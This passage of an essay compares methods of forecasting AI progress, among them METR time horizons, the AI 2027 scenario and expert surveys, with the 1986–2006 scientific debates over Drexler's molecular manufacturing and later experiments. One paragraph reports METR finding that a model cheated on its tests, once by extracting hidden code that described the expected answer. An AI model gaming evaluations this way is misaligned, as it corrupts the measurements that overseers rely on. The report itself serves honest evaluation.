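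Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend since 2024 includes part of this easier range, because GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes. Measuring only from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 113 days. Two points are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason for some caution about the 89-day estimate.

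Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model exploited faults in the test. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

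METR fits an exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It rejects an S-shaped curve on the grounds that growth has shown no sign of slowing. But, as METR acknowledges, the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and small differences in early data can imply very different ceilings. Someone plotting airliner speeds in 1958 would have had the same problem. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for a forecast of the next one or two doublings than for a forecast of the next ten doublings.

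The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026 and which used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check, and the horizons on the original plot doubled about every four months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work month in July 2027. The models did worse where success required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, though newer models came closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier.

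### From the benchmark to the workplace

Even a correct forecast of a 167-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a month of any professional's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The people it times also lack an employee's background, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for an employee. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

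In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own staff's use of AI. He put the real horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates derived from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam allows that an expert might do a METR task up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap unexplained.

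A constant gap would only delay the forecast, by roughly 450 days at the fastest doubling rate, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates the rate of progress on real work as well as the level. A few months of data from one company cannot establish this, but figures of this kind are much closer to what people want to forecast than benchmark results are.

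Forecasters also have to decide what horizon would matter. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo had thought this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered his estimate to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the three forecasters had developed other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. One reason they gave in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was that the event they want to predict may not correspond to any finite time horizon.

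### Comparing with past technologies

A comparison class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. If 100 technologies were once at the stage molecular manufacturing is at now, and 20 of them worked within 30 years, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate of its chances. Forecasters should choose the cases without regard to how they ended, so the list should include Project Orion as well as Tsiolkovsky's rocket.

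The most common problem with the method is deciding which cases count as similar. AI could be grouped with other software, with earlier attempts to imitate living things, or with the few inventions that changed the whole economy, and the forecast depends on which group is used. A forecaster who chooses the group after forming an opinion can get almost any number.

A forecaster can avoid choosing a group by looking only at how long people have tried without success. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that the yearly chance of success is constant and that every possible value of it was equally likely at the start. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If we count from the founding workshop of AI research in 1956, *n* is 70 in 2026, and the rule gives a 30/101, or about 30%, chance of human-level AI within 30 years.

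For molecular manufacturing, counting from *Engines of Creation* in 1986 gives 30/71, or 42%, while counting from Feynman's lecture in 1959 gives 31%. Because the formula leaves out effort and progress, it makes the technology with a tiny research community look at least as close as the one that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. It can show how little we learn from elapsed time alone, but it should not be used to choose between the two forecasts.

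### Asking specialists

Specialists know about obstacles that a trend line does not show. To give useful estimates, they need a precise question and preferably feedback on the accuracy of similar estimates. Long-range forecasters rarely get that feedback, since many will have retired before anyone can check their answers.

The wording of the question can affect a forecast more than the specialists' knowledge does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A survey a year earlier had given 2060 for the question about tasks. Anyone who quotes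 a year from such a survey should also give the question.

Specialists can also disagree about which field is relevant. In 2006, for example, the National Research Council judged Drexler's proposed factories by what laboratories had demonstrated, while Drexler thought the calculations should count for more.

### Scoring old forecasts

Several researchers have gone back to old technology forecasts and counted how many came true. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) examined 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked a panel of experts to judge each one, and they counted fewer than half as correct and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright pointed to the steady fall in the cost of electronic components,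 which had made progress in those fields easier to foresee.

A team including Carie Mullins collected a larger and more varied sample for the US Department of Defense, in a project she reported in 2012. They took forecasts from published sources, checked whether and when each predicted event had happened, and compared the scores by method, field and how far ahead the forecasts looked. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), the team's journal article, reports that quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation predicted dates most accurately. Forecasts from experts more often described events that eventually happened. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest.

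Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts assess forecasts that various writers made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The experts rated the overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information scored significantly better than forecasts about those meant to have a physical effect, such as weapons and vehicles.

Predicting that computers will become cheaper and more common is much easier than predicting that they will think. The three results' agreement about computing therefore favours AI forecasts over molecular manufacturing less than it seems to. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His forecast was also about computing, and it failed even though components became cheaper.

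Political forecasts provide a rare test in which the forecasters gave probabilities from the start. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy declined faster with time on subjects where specialists had no edge even in the short run. Expertise can therefore help over decades, but whether it does has to be checked for each subject.

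Scorers can also disagree about the same kind of evidence. In 2022 the research firm Arb Research graded several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions it could mark clearly right or wrong, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and about a quarter of Heinlein's were. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who commissioned the work, concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine".

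The same year, the programmer Dan Luu examined a different group of forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil and the author Alvin Toffler, and reached a much harsher verdict. He found that most were rarely right, and that the better ones usually had detailed knowledge of their field. Luu also thought that Arb's graders had been too generous with vague statements. He and Arb differ partly because they assessed different people, but they also disagree about how much credit a loosely worded prediction deserves, which more data would not settle.

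In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) of Open Philanthropy reviewed this literature, including a later study by Mullins of long-term forecasts, and found it largely inconclusive. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Few give probabilities, so a scorer cannot tell whether "will" meant 60% or 99%. If six of ten predicted events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 60% chance was well calibrated and one who was certain of all ten was badly overconfident, but both score 60%.

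Muehlhauser also noted that scorers usually have no simple baseline to compare forecasts against. Someone who predicted in 1967 that telephones would still exist in 2000 was right but deserves little credit. The record is also skewed because people reprint striking successes and laughable failures and forget the rest. They remember Newcomb's mistake about aeroplanes but not the astronomers who rightly doubted some other invention. These studies can therefore show which subjects and methods have tended to produce more accurate forecasts, but they do not provide a success rate that applies to Drexler's factories or advanced AI.

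### AI forecasts that people can now check

Recent AI forecasts avoid some of these problems because forecasters made numerical predictions about tests with clear results. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. When it graded the short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

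One surprise at 8.6% would not be strong evidence of poor forecasting, since events given that probability should happen about once in twelve tries. But the institute found the same error on other AI benchmarks, and in 2026 it reported that the median expert it surveyed still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on them. These errors were about test scores, so they do not show that the same people underestimated what AI would do to jobs or scientific research.

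The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first-year predictions with events. They estimated the pace of progress for each quantitative prediction and found that, overall, reality had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, what the scenario reached in 12 months would take about 18. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace. In July a preliminary update raised the quantitative figure to about 75%.

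The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how the grades are combined. Counting each prediction separately, instead of averaging by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse measure and used the lower figure. Extending the 65% pace would move the scenario's final surge from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay the surge further unless AI sped up the research itself.

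In November 2026, evidence appeared that AI was speeding up its own development. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. If METR is right, this effect is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. He and his colleagues now think AI will probably be able to do so in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

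Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR was confident that Anthropic's training computation had not started growing faster, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change.

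*AI 2027* predicted too fast a pace for most of the quantities its authors could measure, but may have predicted too slow a pace for the one that matters most to its conclusion. An average across all its predictions hides that difference. If AI is speeding up AI research, progress could overtake the scenario's schedule even though it started behind. If the acceleration came mainly from spending, it will last only as long as companies can keep increasing their budgets.

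## How scientists criticised molecular manufacturing, 1986 to 2006

Scientists who doubted molecular manufacturing argued about its chemistry, the physics of small machines, or the lack of experiments. They had no measured trend like METR's to extend. They did not all have the same machine in mind, partly because Drexler's account had changed. *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers" that could copy themselves and build almost anything, whereas *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed a fixed factory working mainly with diamond-like materials.

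### Smalley's fingers

Scientific American ran two issues on nanotechnology, in 1996 and 2001. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, describes both as extremely critical of molecular manufacturing. The 2001 issue contained Richard Smalley's best-known objections. Smalley argued that a robot arm building an object one atom at a time would need several fingers, because controlling a reaction would require holding the neighbouring atoms as well as the one being added. Since the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off in the right place.

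In the 2003 letters that Baum introduced, Drexler called this a straw man. He wrote that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines), did not need such fingers. When two molecules react, their atoms stay bonded to neighbours, which hold them in place.

Smalley took this as an admission that an assembler with fingers could not work. He added that placing a molecule would take even more fingers than placing a single atom, because there are more atoms to control. His underlying point doesn't depend on fingers. Suppose 15 atoms take part in a reaction. Specifying their positions takes 45 numbers, three per atom, but an arm with a rigid tool sets only six, three for the tool's position and three for its orientation. The forces between the atoms determine the rest. Smalley expected those forces to produce the wrong reaction most of the time, but Drexler expected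 them to produce the right one if the designer chose the molecules well, because the machinery would keep other reactive molecules away. Chemists can settle this only by working out the energies for each reaction, which neither man did in the letters.

The magazine printed one of Drexler's proposed reactions. A tool carrying a carbon atom pushes it into a strained double bond on the workpiece, twists 90 degrees to weaken its hold on the carbon, and pulls away. This addressed the sticky-fingers problem by specifying how the tool would release the carbon. Smalley did not say which step would fail.

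Smalley also claimed that any system able to do such precise chemistry would need a liquid. Drexler replied that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could do the work of a solvent and a catalyst, and that manufacturers already deposit diamond and semiconductors from vapour. That is a good answer to the claim that making hard materials requires a liquid, but vapour deposition does not control where each molecule lands. Even enzymes depend less on water than Smalley suggested. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the chapter on Drexler's proposals in the National Research Council's review, notes that the proteins that release oxygen in photosynthesis work in a strongly electric boundary region rather than a watery one.

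Smalley's strongest remark was about the very short list of reliable reactions. A short list could be enough for a factory that made only diamond, so it would mainly damage Drexler's larger claim that molecular factories could make a vast range of products. Drexler never supplied the list. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, said its analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, and went on to discuss conveyors, productivity and national security. Smalley then treated the lack of a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow.

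Smalley's objection about fingers assumed a machine that Drexler had not proposed, and his objection about water applied only if Drexler's tools were enzymes. His doubts about controlling a reaction did apply to the actual design, but they were too general to rule it out. His objection to self-copying robots applied much more to Drexler's 1986 book than to the factory in *Nanosystems*.

### Thermal motion, water and biology

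Richard Jones, then a physicist at the University of Sheffield, accepted that molecular machines are possible, because living cells are full of them, but denied that cells are evidence that Drexler's kind of machine is possible. He made his case at a public debate in Nottingham on 26 August 2005, during a summer school for surface scientists, many of whom were in the audience. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) published the transcript in *Nanotechnology*.

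Drexler's factories, Jones said, apply Newton's laws to very small parts, so a force accelerates a part according to its mass. Inside a cell, friction with the surrounding water overwhelms inertia, and water molecules knock everything about at random. The Langevin equation describes this kind of motion. With inertia left out, it becomes:

friction coefficient × velocity = driving force + random force

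A ball 20 nanometres across, about as dense as water and moving through water at one metre per second, would coast for only about 0.02 nanometres after the driving force stopped. That is less than the width of an atom, so a submarine designer's intuitions would not apply at this scale.

Cells exploit random thermal motion. In muscle, Jones said, collisions with water molecules make the working protein change shape. In self-assembly, the same collisions move parts through many arrangements until their sticky patches match. His main example was ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which he said converts energy with more than 95% efficiency. He thought engineers should either borrow such parts from cells or copy their principles in other materials. Jones acknowledged that Drexler knew about thermal motion, but said he had tried to design around it with very stiff materials instead.

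An obvious objection was that evolution had never had the chance to try machines that work without water. Jones answered that a design is optimal only for a particular environment. He "wouldn't exclude the possibility" that Drexler's machines would work in an extreme vacuum at 3 kelvin, close to absolute zero, but he was more interested in machines that work in water at room temperature, which medicine would need. Biology is therefore a strong argument against putting diamond machinery in the bloodstream, but a much weaker one against using it in a sealed factory.

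John Storrs Hall, chief scientist at the molecular-design software company Nanorex, used the same enzyme to argue the opposite. He said that cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria have propellers, and ATP synthase has a motor and a turning shaft. He inferred that the nanoscale is especially well suited to mechanical engineering. But ATP synthase is a soft protein that works in water. It shows that rotating machinery is possible at that size, but not that a rigid gear would work in a vacuum.

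David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, cited a 1999 experiment in which Ho and Lee at Cornell University picked up a single carbon monoxide molecule with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope and bonded it to a chosen iron atom. The reaction took place at a chosen site without a liquid, which Smalley's general claim had seemed to rule out. Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who organised the debate, objected that the experiment took place at 13 kelvin and relied on an electric current instead of mechanical force. Forrest also showed an electric motor made by Alex Zettl and colleagues, in which a gold rotor turned on nested carbon nanotubes. The motor was evidence for hard, low-friction bearings, but Zettl's group had shaped it by etching rather than assembling it from molecules.

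Much of the rest of the case came from simulation. Hall showed simulations of a bearing turning about a billion times a second and a gear assembly that was more than 90% efficient at the right speed. Peter Feibelman, in the audience, said that the formulas such programs use for the forces between atoms were typically terrible unless somebody had checked them against experiment. Hall largely agreed, and said he was developing a better one. Michel Rossi, another questioner, objected that simulations covered at most a few hundred nanoseconds, whereas proteins can take milliseconds to move. Hall rightly replied that a gear turning a billion times a second completes a turn in one nanosecond, so a computer can simulate its whole working cycle. But a wrong formula for the forces gives wrong results however short the cycle is. When Rossi asked why anyone should believe the models, Hall said that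 in the long run belief in them "will only happen when it works".

Afterwards, according to Foresight Institute's *Debate update*, Forrest attributed the continuing scepticism to a "cultural divide between science and engineering". This may explain some of it, but the audience had also asked engineering questions. The physicist Laurence Eaves wanted to know what would turn the cogs and asked for a circuit diagram. Hall sketched a motor driven by changing voltages on two wires, and said that he preferred it to the one in the film and that he and Drexler were still discussing the details.

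### Jones's six questions

A few months after the debate, Jones published *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on his blog, Soft Machines. He listed six weaknesses in Drexler's proposals and suggested research that could begin on each.

The first criticism was that molecular parts such as gears might be unstable even if their designs gave every atom the right number of bonds, because atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves. Experimenters had found that some very small diamond clusters acquire a graphite-like coating. The gears might still last long enough to be useful if rearranging their atoms took a lot of energy. Jones asked for quantum-mechanical calculations on some specific parts.

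His second question was how thermal vibration would affect a whole machine. Jones said that *Nanosystems* set out the theory correctly but applied it only to the tip of a positioning arm. For a part held with stiffness *s*, the typical wobble in one direction is √(*kT*/*s*), where *kT* is the thermal energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a wobble of about 0.02 nanometres, and the part is more than 0.1 nanometres out of place only about a millionth of the time. But Jones noted that simulations fixed the machine's supports in place, whereas real supports would wobble too. If the arm sits at the end of a chain of ten such parts, the typical wobble grows to 0.064 nanometres, and the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres out of place about 12% of the time. A designer can reduce the wobble by using stiffer parts or cooling the machine. Cooling it from 300 to 3 kelvin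 cuts the wobble tenfold, so Jones's concession about very cold machines is important.

Friction was the third problem. Drexler's estimates of sliding friction were much too low where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations. Hall had said in Nottingham that a well-designed system could be more than 99% efficient, and that a badly designed one would overheat in milliseconds. A mechanism that wastes 1% of its remaining power at each of a hundred successive stages turns 63% of the total into heat, which makes unstable parts more likely to rearrange.

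The fourth question was about the motor in *Nanosystems*, which Drexler had worked out only in outline. Electrons would have to jump across a small gap between different materials. The current changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres of change in the gap's width, so the wobble matters here too. Michael Vassar, a supporter, replied that if this motor failed, engineers could design another or drive the machinery from outside. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but supporters based their claims about enormous power on Drexler's motor, and a replacement would need its own figures.

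The fifth challenge was how to keep contaminants out while letting raw materials in. Drexler's "molecular mill" would admit selected molecules and exclude everything else. Jones asked for a rigid valve that excluded oxygen and water with 100% efficiency. When a reader suggested existing filters, Jones replied that perfect separation is thermodynamically impossible, so by his own account nobody could have met the challenge as worded. A demanding standard short of perfection would have been fairer. Keeping a contaminant a million billion times rarer inside than outside takes an energy difference of about 35 *kT* per molecule, which is less than the 50 *kT* barriers Drexler wanted elsewhere. Whether anyone could build a rigid valve that achieved this remained a good question.

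Jones's last question was how to get from present tools to the first factory, for which he wanted a concrete proposal.

Apart from the demand for perfect exclusion, these questions were about how Drexler's machine, as he had described it, might fail. Jones acknowledged that they did not show it would fail, and compared the list to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal, award $2 million for preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

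In early 2006 a group including two supporters, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, published simulations in which a tool reliably placed pairs of carbon atoms on diamond at room temperature. Brian Wang, another supporter, said that this dealt with much of the first challenge, and accused Jones of changing his criteria when Jones disagreed. But Jones had asked from the start about finished parts such as gears, and a successful placement doesn't show that a gear is stable.

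The two sides also disagreed about how many materials a factory could use. Jones thought that keeping the basic operations simple would push designers towards a single material, which could not do everything people wanted. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute answered that this did not follow, since computers already describe structures containing many kinds of atom. Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week* gives Jones's reply that the difficulty lies in turning the description into matter. In Foresight Institute's *MNT Soft Machines debate continues*, Peterson accepted that the choice of materials would be very narrow at first but expected it to widen. Neither could say how far it would widen, because that depends on which reactions work.

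### Moriarty, Phoenix and the first reaction

In December 2004 Moriarty wrote a detailed critique of Freitas's scheme for taking the first steps towards building diamond mechanically. Chris Phoenix defended the scheme, and his correspondence with Moriarty ran to 56 pages. Jones published it early in 2005 in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, along with a discussion in which Moriarty answered readers.

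Freitas proposed growing an upside-down diamond pyramid with a reactive molecule at its point, then picking it up and using it as a tool. Moriarty doubted that anyone could grow a pyramid with such a sharp point. In a comment on Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Phoenix replied that growing one was unnecessary, because a broken microscope tip might bond to the tool molecule when lowered onto it. He conceded that the bonds would be random and the tool less stiff and less well understood, but thought it would be good enough for experiments.

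Moriarty's objections covered the whole procedure. To add material to diamond, a tool must first remove a hydrogen atom from the surface, because hydrogen covers the carbon and stops it reacting. A different tool must then deliver carbon to the same spot. Moriarty set out a seven-step sequence and asked how the operator would change tools without losing the place, and how the tools would be recharged. He also noted that in one simulation a tool had succeeded only 20% of the time. At that rate, ten successive placements would all succeed about once in ten million attempts. The better simulation results of 2006 weakened this objection, but they did not show how to change tools or find the spot again.

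Moriarty and Phoenix also disagreed about what counted as mechanosynthesis. According to Moriarty, Phoenix regarded an ordinary microscope tip as a molecular tool. Moriarty insisted on a tool with a known, deliberately chosen molecule at its end, as Drexler had specified. By that standard, nobody had yet performed even the simplest reaction in *Nanosystems*, pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface mechanically. Experimenters had removed hydrogen with electric fields and currents, and Moriarty was annoyed that supporters cited such work as confirmation.

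A reader called Hal then argued for judging a forecast on its own terms. One reaction in *Nanosystems* requires two tools to approach almost the same spot at right angles, and Moriarty had objected that real tips are too blunt, even with a radius of one nanometre. Hal replied that the reaction belonged to a mature technology, so the shape of present-day tips was irrelevant. He added that anyone who thought suitable tips would always be impossible should say why.

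Moriarty answered that the limit applied to any tip. The atoms at a solid's surface settle into certain arrangements, so no future toolmaker could choose facets and angles at will. This is the right sort of answer, because it would apply to Drexler's factory as well as to a laboratory in 2005, but it is not proof. Two rounded ends of that radius would collide if both had to touch points 0.3 nanometres apart, but not if the reactive molecules stuck out far enough. Drexler had not drawn the supports in enough detail to show which was the case. Since he claimed that the machine was possible, he or his supporters needed to provide at least one workable design.

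Moriarty called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules an "inspiring yet demonstrably valid concept", but he thought *Nanosystems* lacked its lowest level, the detailed chemistry for a particular material. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes a later interview in which he praised Drexler's choice of materials as "careful and clever". Hydrogen-covered diamond is a good choice because its surface does not rearrange as many others do. Moriarty accepted Drexler's example as a research problem but rejected the extension to "virtually anything", because he could not see why anyone would expect the method to work for nearly every element.

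After the letters, Moriarty and Freitas agreed to keep working on the chemistry together and to submit any results to a peer-reviewed journal. Jones remained sceptical, but in *The mechanosynthesis debate*, published on Soft Machines, he welcomed a proposal specific enough to criticise in such detail. He added that claims of a very short timetable were "simply not credible".

### Who has to prove what

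In Nottingham, Hall said that his side had met nothing like a "showstopper", meaning proof that something could not be done. Moriarty found this hard to reconcile with the lack of any mechanosynthesis experiments. Feibelman said the problem was that there were "no showstarters". Forrest agreed that the laboratory work still had to be done, but said that theoretical studies of removing a hydrogen atom gave reason to expect success.

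Hall's definition set too low a standard for spending large sums, since a proposal can easily have no known fatal flaw when it is poorly understood. Feibelman's complaint would have applied to every untested machine, including Tsiolkovsky's rocket in 1903. It justified starting with experiments but gave no reason to think they would fail.

Hal made a similar point about the burden of proof in the discussion of the six challenges. He was undecided about whether Drexler's programme would work. Because supporters promised such extraordinary things, he thought they had to show that the technology worked, and until then the proper response was "we'll see". Wang accepted that the burden lay with supporters but said nobody could reasonably expect volunteers to meet it in their spare time. Jones's imaginary $2 million grant would have dealt with both complaints, because it would have paid for a few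 calculations and experiments, which need much less evidence to justify them than a factory does.

Jones also argued from the behaviour of other scientists. While preparing a lecture on machines made of DNA, he went through more than 500 papers that cited an important 1998 paper. He estimated that several hundred people were working in that field, although its leaders also complained about funding. Molecular manufacturing had only a handful of papers, and he concluded that its supporters had failed to persuade scientists that the idea was worth pursuing. Wang blamed the risk to a researcher's career. Either explanation gives a reason to expect slow progress, but a shortage of researchers is little evidence of whether the reactions would work.

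### The 2006 review

The National Research Council committee looked at two ways of reaching atomic precision. Chipmakers were getting there from above, by drawing ever finer patterns on silicon with light, a process called lithography. In 2006 the newest factories made wires as narrow as 90 nanometres. The committee calculated that if the smallest dimension in large-scale manufacturing halved roughly every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. Forty years allows eight halvings:

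90 nanometres / 2⁸ ≈ 0.35 nanometres

Neighbouring atoms in silicon are about 0.24 nanometres apart, so the estimate is about right. Reaching exactly 0.24 nanometres would take about 43 years. The halving time affects the result more, since eight halvings take 32 years at four years each and 56 years at seven years each.

The committee warned that silicon transistors fail well before they reach atomic size, so chipmakers might have no reason to keep shrinking them, and nobody could predict the inventions that would give them one. It also warned that reaching atomic size by the projected date would not produce Drexler's factory, because lithography draws patterns on a surface, whereas he wanted to build solid objects molecule by molecule.

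The committee gave no date for factories like Drexler's, which would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large objects cheaply. It acknowledged that technical arguments existed for all three and identified no mistake in them. It concluded that people could already calculate how perfect and complex the products might eventually be, but that these qualities "cannot be predicted with confidence". It said the best route to such a factory could not be predicted with confidence either.

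A calculation gives the factory's speed if the reactions work as the models assume, but a prediction also requires reasons to believe the models and to think that somebody will find a way to build the machine. The committee compared Drexler's analysis to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper, and its verdict would have applied to that paper too. The verdict therefore doesn't count against Drexler's physics, but it does count against anyone who quoted his performance figures as a forecast.

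The committee wanted scientists to identify the basic experimental steps the long-term goal depended on, and to run small tests that would be valuable in their own right. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

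## What later experiments showed about the nanotechnology forecasts

By the end of 2026, researchers had done enough of the experiments the National Research Council wanted for readers to judge several parts of Drexler's forecast separately. Some parts were much more accurate than others.

### Designed proteins and folded DNA

Drexler's 1981 proposal depended on engineers designing proteins before biologists could predict how natural ones fold, and he was right about the order. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington designed a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold not seen in nature. They made it, and its structure matched the design to roughly the width of an atom. Software that reliably predicts natural folds came only in 2020, from Google DeepMind. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Demis Hassabis and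 John Jumper shared the other half for predicting protein structures.

DNA proved even easier to build with. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded one long strand into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, using some 200 short strands as staples. Four years later Nadrian Seeman's group built a small assembly line from DNA. A walking device passed three stations, each of which could either add a gold particle to it or not, so the line could make eight different products.

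Drexler expected machines of this kind to build better machines by positioning reactive molecules, but that has barely begun. Seeman's stations delivered ready-made particles of thousands of atoms each. In 2022 Baker's group designed protein rings that fit around protein axles and found them in several rotated positions, but nothing drove the rings to turn. Protein designers mostly want medicines and catalysts, so their success is weak evidence of how soon anyone will attempt the next stage of Drexler's plan. Researchers used microscopes, not machines of this kind, to carry out the first controlled mechanical reactions.

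### Chemistry by force

In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded Philip Moriarty, who had criticised the lack of experiments, about £1.7 million for a five-year experimental project on mechanosynthesis. In 2011 his group reported an experiment on silicon, whose surface atoms sit in tilted pairs. At 5 kelvin the researchers brought a microscope tip close enough to form a single bond with a pair, and the force of that bond flipped the pair to tilt the other way, without any electric current. But no atom moved between the tip and the surface, and the project's published work stayed mostly with silicon and carbon-60 molecules rather than the diamond reactions that Freitas had proposed.

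Other groups had already moved atoms by force. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote the letters "Si" at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface. The tip was a problem in all this work, because the operator usually doesn't know how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change on contact.

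### The inverted microscope

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, dealt with this problem by swapping the positions of the tip and the sample in a scanning tunnelling microscope. The moving probe ends in a flat silicon terrace, tens of nanometres across, instead of a needle. This terrace is the workpiece, and molecules standing on the surface below it serve as the sharp tips. As the terrace passes over one of these molecules, the current between them produces an image of the terrace. The molecules all have the same known structure, so the operator only has to find one that is standing upright.

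The company had worked on such molecules for years without publishing much. According to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the company's scientists, papers on mechanically building diamond stopped in 2011 and gave way to patent applications. The paper announced in the post used a simple tool, a germanium atom with four short arms. Three arms bind to a silicon surface, and the fourth points away from it and can react once it loses its iodine atom.

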